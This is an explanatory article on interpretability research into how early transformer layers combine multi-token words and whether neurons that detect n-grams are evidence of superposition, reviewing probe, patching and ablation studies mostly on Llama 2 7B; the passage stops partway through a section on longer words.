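# How early transformer layers represent n-grams and multi-token words, and whether this is evidence of superposition

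## Why must a language model join tokens, and what would superposition mean here?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols from a vocabulary fixed before training. Many words, names and set phrases therefore reach the network in pieces, which its early layers have to join. Researchers call this process detokenization.

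In 2023 a team found several neurons that together signal the phrase "social security", though each also fires for many unrelated phrases. The team took this to be the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Superposition means, roughly, that a network represents more things than it has neurons or dimensions. If superposition is common, inspecting a network one neuron at a time will never fully explain what it does, so it matters whether this example is sound.

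### Tokens and words

Token boundaries often don't match word boundaries. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. "Social security" is two tokens, but the phrase means something that neither word means alone. "Harvard" is a single token when a space comes before it. Without the space, such as at the start of a line, it becomes "Har" and "vard", and "vard" alone doesn't indicate a university.

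An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a bigram is a run of two. "Social security" is a bigram and also a compound word, which here means two words whose joint meaning differs from that of each alone.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned for that vocabulary entry during training. Each layer then reads the vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

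Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Because heads in these models cannot use later positions, the model can first represent "social security" as a unit at the position of "security". A head that attends to the previous token can add information about "social" there.

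The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Leaving attention aside, one MLP layer changes the residual stream $h$ at a given position as follows:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{in}}\right) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\ell$ numbers the layers and $\gamma$ rescales the vector to a standard size. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ computes many weighted sums of the rescaled vector's components, and $b_{\text{in}}$ adds a constant bias to each sum. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each result separately. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero; the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied use a smoother variant, the GeLU. Each output of $\sigma$ is the activation of one neuron. $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the activations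 back into a vector of the stream's size. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Why adding the pieces is not enough

After attention, the residual stream at the last token of a name holds roughly the sum of a vector for the current token and a vector for the previous one. The model still has to join the two tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied how a model recalls the sports that athletes play, uses a pair of basketball players to explain why the sum is not enough.

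Let $m$ and $t$ be the vectors for the first names Michael and Tim, and $j$ and $d$ those for the surnames Jordan and Duncan. Whatever the vectors are,

$$(m + j) + (t + d) = (m + d) + (t + j)$$

A linear detector, which only takes a weighted sum of the components, must satisfy this identity. Suppose it scores Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan 1 each. Whatever its weights, the scores of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan must then also add up to 2, so at least one of these two strangers scores as high as a real player. Recognizing a basketball player therefore depends on the combination of first name and surname, and can't be done by adding a separate score for each.

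The model must compute a logical AND, and a single neuron can do this. Let $x$ be 1 if the previous token is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the current token is "Jordan" and 0 otherwise. The neuron ReLU$(x + y - 1)$ outputs 1 when both tokens match. Otherwise the input to the ReLU is 0 or −1, so the neuron outputs 0. In the formula above, this neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ picks out the two tokens, and its bias is −1.

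The DeepMind team also devised a test, called the non-linear excess, for whether a quantity inside a model behaves like an AND of two tokens. It takes the quantity's average value when both tokens are present, subtracts the averages when only the first and only the second are present, and adds back the average when neither is. A perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a quantity that just adds the two tokens gives 0, and an OR gives −1. The team compared the excess before and after a neuron's nonlinearity to find out whether the neuron computes the AND or only passes on one from an earlier layer.

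A model that used one neuron for every n-gram would soon run out of neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams. Almost all of them are useless, but the rest still include compound words, technical terms, place names and the names of everyone the training text mentions often. The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied have from about 12,000 to about 524,000 neurons each, counting all layers.

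A neuron can help detect more than one full name, but this introduces errors. For example, a neuron with positive weights on all four names and a bias of −1 fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It also fires for Tim Jordan, because it computes "Michael or Tim, followed by Jordan or Duncan". When it fires for a real player, its activation alone does not identify which one to later layers. Such errors, which arise when features share neurons or directions, are called interference.

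### The detokenization hypothesis

The name and the idea come from *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic. Their main aim was to design an architecture with more interpretable neurons, since most neurons in language models had been hard to interpret. They replaced the usual activation function with one that multiplies each value by its softmax weight, so that large activations suppress small ones. A value of 4 on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while four neurons with a value of 1 each come out at a quarter. Training with this function therefore favors putting a feature on one neuron over spreading it across several.

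The early layers of these modified models contain a neuron that fires on "ing" when the token before it is "Trend", in effect a neuron for "Trending". Many others fire for multi-token or compound words. Three neurons fire on the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and others fire on "<" in Python code, chat logs or web markup. The last layers show the reverse, with one neuron that fires on "st" and raises the probability that "rag" comes next, as when the model is spelling out "stragglers".

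The general account, in which early layers turn tokens into meaningful units, middle layers handle abstract concepts and late layers turn the results back into tokens, was a conjecture that the paper called very preliminary. The researchers had picked the examples informally and made no systematic comparison with ordinary models, where they had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP neurons despite considerable effort. The label was also loose from the start, since it covered a neuron for the German "die" that distinguishes the meaning of a single token by its context and joins no tokens.

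A later note by the researchers weakens the evidence somewhat further. They had judged whether neurons in general had a clear meaning by looking at the snippets of text that activate each neuron most strongly, and they came to think that these snippets reveal little about what a neuron does at lower activations. A neuron can look like a "Trending" neuron when it is most active but respond to a mix of other things when it is less active.

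The paper has only indirect evidence of superposition. With the new activation function alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalization step, which scales weak activations back up, recovered the loss. The paper suggests that this step may have let through features spread across neurons, and that the models needed those features to perform well. It calls this evidence circumstantial, which seems right, since normalization can help a network in other ways too. The "Trending" neuron was found in a network designed to favour single-neuron features, so it can't show how ordinary networks represent joined words.

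Gurnee and colleagues connected the two ideas. If early layers build a "pseudo-vocabulary" of joined units, it might include every common n-gram, and a list that long is a natural candidate for superposition. They looked for superposition in ordinary models.

### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

Writers in this debate often confuse three terms. All three depend on the idea of a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token ends the phrase social security".

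A neuron is monosemantic if it fires for one feature and polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated ones. A feature has a distributed representation if a combination of neurons represents it, rather than a single neuron. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a researcher can establish polysemanticity or a distributed representation by examining one neuron or one feature. Superposition is a property of the whole layer, so establishing it requires comparing the number of features with the number of neurons.

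Small invented layers show how far the three can come apart:

| Layer | Polysemantic neurons? | Distributed features? | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons, all of which fire for "social security" and for nothing else | No | Yes | No |
| Ten neurons; dice and poetry both activate the first, and the other nine stay silent | Yes | No | No |
| Two neurons and two features; one feature sets the neurons to (1, 1), the other to (1, −1) | Yes | Yes | No |
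| 100 neurons, each of which fires for one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels | Yes | No | Yes |

Both neurons in the two-neuron layer respond to both features. But the sum of their activations isolates one feature and the difference isolates the other, with no error, even when both are present, because the layer stores the two features along perpendicular diagonals. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a rotation of this kind to show that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. It adds that polysemantic neurons also occur in models with capacity to spare, as in the table's ten-neuron layer.

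The Python and romance layer comes from Gurnee and colleagues. It represents 200 features with 100 neurons. Each feature uses a single neuron, which it shares with one other feature, so that each neuron represents one Python feature and one romance feature. This works because a text is rarely about both, and later layers can use the context to tell which feature a neuron represents.

The table has no row for superposition without polysemantic neurons because that combination is impossible. If every feature activates some neuron and there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, and much of the argument over n-grams is about how strongly they support it.

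*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, which can also produce a distributed representation. Suppose a network has neurons for colours and neurons for shapes. A green square activates the "green" and "square" neurons, each of which keeps its single meaning. With four colours and four shapes, eight neurons cover sixteen kinds of object. This looks like superposition only if we count the sixteen combinations as features, rather than the eight colours and shapes. Compound words make better test cases than phrases such as "green square" because the meaning of a compound like "social security" can't be derived from the meanings of "social" and "security".

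Shi and colleagues define superposition more exactly. They write the layer's activation as $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. A set of features is in superposition if every direction in the set overlaps with at least one other, so that $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle \neq 0$, and if a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. They then divide the number of recoverable features by the number of dimensions. A ratio above 1 means that the layer holds more features than it could with perpendicular directions. The recovery condition matters because a layer can represent many n-grams with overlapping directions and still mix them so thoroughly that their values are lost.

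### Storing features and computing them

Superposition lets the residual stream store more features than it has dimensions, so it can carry them from the earlier layers that computed them to later layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this kind of storage in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but kept more than two, with some interference, when features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

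The survey by Shi and colleagues gives an even smaller example, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the other, and otherwise 0. The network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, and a decoder reads the first feature as ReLU$(h)$ and the second as ReLU$(-h)$. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p$ = 1 percent, the decoder recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance, while a purely linear decoder never recovers more than half.

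In neuron superposition, also called computational superposition, features share neurons while they are being computed. The AND of "social" and "security", for example, does not exist until some MLP neurons compute it. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines the term as computing with more features than neurons, in contrast to a one-to-one match between them. It also shows that the required width grows faster for computing features than for storing them. Storing features that are rarely active together takes a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A fixed-depth network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length.

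Components that mix several features are weaker evidence of superposition in the residual stream than in an MLP. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave identically, so features have no reason to be aligned with the stream's individual components. Mixed components are therefore expected there with or without superposition, which is why Gurnee and colleagues do not call them neurons. Some compression of the stream is still likely, because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons in the layers that write to it. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the ratio is about 100 neurons per dimension halfway through a 50-layer transformer. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives training a reason to align features with individual neurons, so mixed neurons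 need an explanation.

### What would count as evidence

To say that early layers hold n-grams in superposition, one would first have to show that their neurons join tokens. The neurons' activations should reflect an AND of the tokens that a sum of token vectors could not produce. A given n-gram should also be represented across several neurons, and each of those neurons should fire for unrelated n-grams too, in a large body of text and over its whole range of activation. These observations would establish polysemantic neurons and distributed features, both of which the two-neuron layer in the table has.

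Inferring superposition from this requires two further claims, which Gurnee and colleagues state openly. The neuron axes must be meaningful, so that the mixing is more than a rotation, and the features must outnumber the neurons. The second claim depends on how many n-grams the model represents, which may be far fewer than occur in text, and nobody can measure that number directly. Counting n-grams is at least conceivable, because a text either ends in "social security" at a given token or it does not. For features in general, by contrast, *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three working definitions and commits to none.

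Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result in which suitable untrained MLPs, with random weights, already make every pairwise AND of their inputs readable from their neurons. Being able to read "social security" off a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there, or that anything later in the model depends on it. To test whether the model depends on it, researchers have to intervene on the neurons and see whether the model's predictions change.

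## Where in the network do several tokens become one word?

As with "social security", a model can represent a split word as a whole only at its last token, unless it guesses the ending. If early layers join tokens, the residual stream at that last token should change from representing a fragment to representing the word. In 2024 several groups looked for this change in ordinary models, testing thousands of words instead of studying a few hand-picked neurons. Others extended the work to more models in 2026. Many of the measurements come from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

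### Words and nonwords

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first asked whether a model distinguishes words from meaningless strings of tokens. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept a position it has in real words, so "ing" stayed at the end. For every layer of Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier labelled each test item as a word or nonword by comparing the vector at its last token with the four most similar vectors in a training set.

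Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and rose steeply between layers 2 and 6. It peaked at 89 percent at layer 13 and slipped after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B followed the same pattern.

The classifier might only have detected that some runs of tokens are common. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where accuracy reached only 61 percent. They concluded that the result depends on the whole word being present. This control is weaker than it looks, because a model that tracked only how familiar a run of tokens is would also have less information one token earlier. The classifier's mistakes fit both explanations. It labelled the rare word "Unitarianism" as gibberish and the invented "nonwith" as a word.

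### Reading the word from its last token

A stronger test is whether one can tell which word the vector represents. Kaplan and colleagues randomly split single-token words, such as "cats", into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They gave the model the pieces after 100 tokens of the original text. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary and counted a success when the closest embedding was that of the unsplit word.

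Correct answers became common from layer 8 and peaked at more than 80 percent at layer 15. For 93.2 percent of the words, at least one layer gave the correct answer. The rates were only slightly lower without the preceding text, so that text can't explain them. The model also seems to have done more than add the vectors for the pieces, since there is no obvious reason why the sum of the vectors for "ca" and "ts" should be closer to "cats" than to any other token.

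Misspelled words gave the same result, but weaker. The researchers swapped two adjacent letters, deleted one or inserted one, producing strings such as "develoment" that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. The vector at the last token matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 percent of cases at the best layer, and in 66 percent of cases at at least one layer.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that uses the model itself to interpret a vector. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the vector from its last token, such as the last token of "unhappiness". The model passed if it wrote out all the tokens of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B passed for 64 percent of words, although it had never received such vectors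 as input during training. For 22.6 percent of words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored representation of these words, though the technique could also have missed some.

This test is not conclusive, because a vector that held "un", "h" and "appiness" side by side, without joining them, might also let the model write them out again. A practical application in the same paper partly addresses this problem. The researchers turned the vectors into new vocabulary entries, so the model could read and write each of these words as a single token. They fitted a linear map and a small correction but left the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they also built entries by averaging the pieces' embeddings.

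| Share of next tokens predicted correctly | Original vocabulary | Entries from last-token vectors | Entries from averaged pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The vector at the last token therefore contains something useful that the average of the pieces lacks. This could be just the order of the pieces, which an average discards. If the vector were only an ordered list of the pieces, each piece should still be easy to find in it.

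### The pieces become harder to find

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found the opposite. They trained linear probes, classifiers that use only weighted sums of a vector's components, to identify nearby tokens from the residual streams of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each layer, they used 428,000 tokens of varied text to train separate probes for the current token, each of the three previous tokens, and the next token.

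They then tested the probes on factual prompts about subjects such as *Star Wars*, using only the prompts that each model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3). At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of subjects, and it did not appear at tokens outside subjects. Names and multi-token words in Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. When a subject was a single token, however, the probes could still identify the preceding token almost every time.

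Feucht and colleagues call the effect erasure and attribute it to the model overwriting the tokens with a representation of the word or name. But a linear probe can fail when the information is still present, and it must survive in some form, because Kaplan's team could get the model to write out the pieces of many words from vectors at similar depths. A vector that represents the word as a unit would explain both results, since a model that can identify the word can also recover its spelling.

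Feucht and colleagues used erasure to search for the units that a model forms. Their erasure score for a sequence of $n$ tokens, from position $p$ to position $q$, is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{\text{inside}} \delta(t,i) - \sum_{\text{before}} \delta(t,i)}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probe assigns to the token at position $t+i$ when applied to the vector at position $t$. The two sums cover every position $t$ in the sequence and the tokens one and two places before it ($i = -1$ and $i = -2$). The first sum includes the tokens that lie inside the sequence, and the second includes those that come before its start. The score is therefore high when the probe's probability falls for tokens inside the sequence but not for those before it.

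For "Calgary", which Llama 2 splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary", the formula has seven terms, four for tokens inside the word and three for tokens before it. If the probes could no longer recover the inside tokens at all but recovered the others as well as before, the score would be 4/7, about 0.57. The fragment "g" and "ary" scores worse because the probes at "ary" also fail to recover "Cal", which lies outside the fragment. Dividing by $2n+1$ doesn't make scores fully comparable across word lengths, since the same ideal case gives 0.4 for a two-token word and 0.67 for a four-token word.

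To segment a document, an algorithm scores every possible sequence and selects the highest-scoring one. It then keeps adding the next highest that doesn't overlap with anything already selected, until it has covered the text. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.582 and "low bass" 0.415, while "together" with its comma scored 0.028.

On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 that occurred more than once, and 44.9 percent of them were multi-token words or names. But it found only 1.6 percent of the multi-token words in the articles and the same share of the names. These figures depend on using layer 9 as the endpoint, since the four other layers the researchers tried gave at most 0.3 percent. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, only 5 percent of about 900 sequences were words or names. The rest included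 set phrases such as "by per capita income", which might well be units, but also "are brownish" and "an unincorpor", which are hard to see as units.

A reliable list of this kind would help with the question of superposition, because it would give a rough count of the n-grams a model represents. This list is far too incomplete to provide that count. As Feucht and colleagues acknowledge, there is no independent record of what a model treats as a unit, so nobody can tell whether "are brownish" is a real unit or an error of the method. The probes are better evidence than the list that the model joins tokens into words.

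### Removing and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they either removed one layer (both attention and the MLP) or swapped two neighbouring layers, and measured how much the predictions changed.

The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy without retraining. Removing middle layers did little harm, and swapping them did even less. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic in every model, spreading the predictions over a great many tokens.

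From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four stages. The first layers perform detokenization, the middle layers build up features, later layers turn these into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen those predictions. The boundaries are approximate, and one layer may take part in several stages.

The damage from removing the first layer is poor evidence for detokenization specifically, because every token passes through that layer, including single-token words, and all later layers have adapted to its output. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, and they place the start of joining immediately after it.

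Their attention measurements are more specific. Attention went mostly to nearby tokens in early layers and became less local with depth. They also compared 16-token sequences ending in a four-token word, such as "shenanigans", with sequences whose last four tokens do not form a word. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, one attention head attended most strongly from the word's last token to its first, and it showed no similar pattern in the other sequences.

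### Nearby tokens and distant context

If early layers mainly join tokens, they should make little use of text further back. In the last post of *Fact Finding* (2023), the series that includes the work on athletes, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the first 10 to 20 percent of layers specialize in local processing. They recorded a model's residual stream at a token in ordinary text, then recorded it again with the text cut to the last few tokens up to that point. If the layers up to a given depth use only nearby tokens, the two vectors at that depth should be nearly identical.

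The Google DeepMind team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They first subtracted the average vector over all tokens, because a large shared component would make any two vectors look alike. With five tokens of context, similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones, declining gradually between layers 0 and 10 and then levelling off. It was below 1 even in the early layers, and it was usually not close to 1 with ten tokens of context either. The team called this a soft specialization.

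The team also cut the text to just the current token and the marker that opens every text. Similarity was then much lower than with five tokens, even right after the first layer. This rules out the explanation that cutting the context could hardly matter early on because the current token dominates the vector at first and each layer changes it only a little. In this test, the first layer already used neighbouring tokens, which contradicts the view that its output depends only on the current one.

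The result is stronger evidence of a bias toward nearby tokens than of a separate local stage. The vector after a given layer contains everything that layer and the earlier ones have added. Most of the drop in similarity happens between layers 0 and 10, so a good deal of distant context must enter in those layers too.

Similarity also depended on the kind of token. With ten tokens of context, it was extremely high after the first layer for tokens made of letters (including word fragments but not the most common words), lower for common words such as "of" and "that", and lowest for punctuation. The team guessed that the model has to join fragments before it can do much else with them, but can start gathering information about a clause at a comma immediately. This fits detokenization, but the team did not test the explanation.

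### How early is early?

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, repeated the search in twelve models from eight families, but intervened on the models instead of observing them. They used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. They again tested single-token words that had been artificially split, and counted a reconstruction as successful if, near the end of the network, the vector at the last piece resembled the one the model computes for the unsplit word.

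When this resemblance was stronger, the model more often made the same prediction for the split word as for the unsplit one. The most likely next token matched 78 percent of the time in the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, against 24 percent in the lowest fifth. Llama 2 7B handled "ad" plus "vanced" well but "advance" plus "d" badly. After the second split it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

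One of their pairs is "poor", split into "po" and "or", and "error", split into "err" and "or". The model reconstructed "poor" well (similarity 0.91) and "error" badly (0.48). Both words end in the same token, so copying the vector at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run has no effect until that vector contains information about the token before it. In layers after that point, the copied vector leads the later layers towards "poor", although the input was "error".

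In Llama 2 7B, copying the vector after layer 2 (counting from zero) closed 80 percent of the gap between failure and success for two-token words. For six-token words, closing that much of the gap required copying the vector after layer 6. The third token added about three layers, and each further token added less than one.

The number of layers a model needed to combine a word's tokens depended mainly on how it encodes token order. Models whose attention uses rotary encoding, which reflects the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. Size, depth and tokenizer did not separate the two groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative distances let an attention head pick out the previous token in a single step, but they have not tested this. Their method can't cover rare words and names that the tokenizer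 always splits, because it needs a single-token version of each word for comparison.

The different methods place the process at quite different depths, even within Llama 2 7B:

| Evidence at the last token | Words tested | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the vector transfers most of the word's identity (Busigin and Pinter) | Single-token words split in two | 2 |
| The model can write out the word from the vector (Kaplan and colleagues) | Words that are always split | Best at 5–7 |
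| A classifier separates words from nonwords (Kaplan and colleagues) | Words that are always split | Best at 13 |
| The vector is closest to the unsplit word's embedding (Kaplan and colleagues) | Single-token words split into 2–5 pieces | Best at 15 |

These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Copying works once the vector contains enough information for later layers to do the remaining processing, so it could succeed while the vector still represents "po" and "or" separately. Matching an embedding requires the vector to resemble the word's input form, which may happen only several layers later, or never for words that the model represents differently. "Early to middle layers" is therefore a fair description, and the essential information is present well before the word is easiest to read.

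The process also works when text is split much more finely than ordinary tokenizers split it. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested models on text split into single characters, without explicit word boundaries, and found that the models rebuild many of the usual tokens internally.

All of this evidence concerns the residual stream at the last token, where the result of joining appears. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 token embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and joined words have to fit into the same space. This bears on how the stream stores words, but doesn't show how the MLP neurons compute them. The vector for "unhappiness" would look the same whether a single dedicated neuron produced it or fifty neurons each contributed a part while also firing for unrelated words. Distinguishing these cases requires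 measuring the neurons themselves.

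## How do attention and MLP layers combine the tokens?

Llama 2 7B mostly starts joining the tokens of a two-token word in its second layer (Layer 1 in Busigin and Pinter, who count from zero). Attention brings information about the first token to the position of the second, and the MLP appears to combine it with the information already there. The evidence for the attention step is stronger than the evidence for the MLP step.

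### Pairs of words that share a token

Busigin and Pinter call the resemblance between a split word and its unsplit form canonicity, and compute it at the last piece as a cosine similarity:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{unsplit}}\right)$$

They measure it after layer 30, the second-to-last, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. They then pair a split that the model reconstructs well with one that it reconstructs badly, requiring their scores to differ by at least 0.30.

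| What differs | Reconstructed well | Reconstructed badly | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| Second token | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 6,254 |

The words "poor" and "error" end in the same token, so any difference at the last position has to come through attention. In "folder" and "food", attention reads from the same first token, so the difference should come mainly from how the model processes the second token.

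To find out which component matters, the researchers apply activation patching to one component at a time, copying its output at the last position from the good run into the bad one. They report the share of the gap that the copy closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{bad}}}{c_{\text{good}} - c_{\text{bad}}}$$

Each $c$ measures similarity to the unsplit form of the good word, such as "poor". It averages about 0.43 in the bad run and 0.95 in the good one, so closing half the gap means reaching about 0.69.

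### What attention contributes

When the first token differs, copying the output of Layer 1 attention closes 53 percent of the gap, more than any other single component in any layer. Copying components from the previous layer has no effect. Copying the Layer 1 attention output also makes the model's most likely next token match the one for the unsplit good word more often, raising the match rate from 3.5 to 27.6 percent. The rate is 60.4 percent for the good split itself, and only 3.9 percent when the attention output is copied from an unrelated word.

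Three heads account for most of the effect. Copying head 27 alone closes 17 percent of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closes 7 percent. Copying all three closes 39 percent, well above the combined 24 percent, so their contributions reinforce each other. The effect depends on the information these heads take from the first token, since copying only their attention patterns, which determine the positions they read from, changes almost nothing.

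The three heads' output is only weakly aligned with the embedding of the unsplit word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Words tend to be reconstructed better when the three heads write more in that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a small nudge that depends on the identity of the first token.

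Other studies support the attention step without relying on these pairs. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traced which components contribute to each vector in Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of ordinary text. Among the most important heads in the lower layers, it found some that pass information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* split text into characters and blocked attention among the characters of a word in the first five layers. This made the word harder to recover in all three models tested. The mask, as defined, also stops each character from attending to itself, which may account for some of the effect.

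### What the MLP contributes

The results reverse for pairs like "folder" and "food". The Layer 1 attention outputs are nearly the same in the two runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Copying them closes 1 percent of the gap, while copying the Layer 1 MLP output closes 53 percent.

Removing that output at the last position lowers average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the previous layer's MLP output lowers it by a similar amount, but removing any one MLP after Layer 3 has little effect.

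Busigin and Pinter's copying experiment does not establish their conclusion that the MLP composes the two tokens. The conclusion is plausible because recognizing a combination requires a nonlinear step, but the MLP output from the "folder" run also contains information about "lder" alone. Copying that output into the "food" run might simply give later layers the information about "lder", which they could then combine with "fo". Copying from another word that ends in "lder" but begins differently could separate these explanations, but the paper's control used unrelated words.

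In the pairs with different first tokens, the last token is the same in both runs. Copying the MLP output of Layer 2 still closes 28 percent of the gap, so this output must also depend on the first token. The MLP could be passing on what attention delivered instead of computing an AND. The non-linear excess, the Google DeepMind team's test for an AND, would distinguish the two, but Busigin and Pinter did not use it.

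Indirect evidence also suggests that addition is not enough in Llama models. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the sum of two pieces' vectors with the vector for the whole word. In Llama models, the two had only moderate structural similarity at the embedding layer, and the similarity dropped almost immediately after that layer.

### Does the MLP look words up?

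Kaplan and colleagues proposed that MLP layers retrieve a stored representation of the word once attention has gathered its pieces. The idea draws on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output weights are a value that the neuron adds to the residual stream when the key matches.

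Busigin and Pinter tested this by multiplying the output of the Layer 1 MLP by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at the normal strength, $\alpha = 1$, and then declined. They found no threshold or plateau and concluded that the MLP can't be performing a discrete key-value lookup.

That conclusion does not follow, because $\alpha$ scales the output after the neurons have already fired. Suppose that a single neuron stores "poor" and is either fully on or fully off. When it is on, it adds a vector $v$ to the rest of the stream, $r$. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, the similarity between the scaled result and the normal one is

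$$\cos(r + \alpha v,\; r + v) = \frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2(1+\alpha^2)}}$$

This is 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$, 1 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.86 at $\alpha = 4$. A completely discrete lookup would therefore also produce a smooth rise and then a decline.

The measurement is taken many layers later, and those layers could have turned a gradual change into a sudden one. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when one activation after the first layer is gradually changed into another, the model's output barely changes within certain regions but changes sharply at their boundaries. The smooth curve is therefore some evidence about how later layers respond, although averaging over words can hide sudden changes that occur at different strengths for different words. Learning how the MLP itself works would require varying its input, for example by gradually strengthening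 the signal from attention, and recording which neurons respond.

The result is also compatible with many neurons each contributing a little. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the next token that scored highest in the layer's combined output was not the top-scoring token for any individual neuron.

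*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how such a sum could compute an AND. Each neuron activates when at least two inputs from its own random subset are present. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both "social" and "security" gives a good estimate of whether both are present, provided that few inputs are active at once. Scaling the output of such a layer would also give a smooth curve. Because Busigin and Pinter copied, removed or scaled the whole MLP output, their experiments can't show whether one neuron or hundreds produced the effect.

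### Longer words

"Anticipation" and "participation" can be split so that only the first piece differs, with "ant" or "part" followed by "ic", "ipa" and "tion". Information about the first piece could reach "tion" directly or through the pieces in between.

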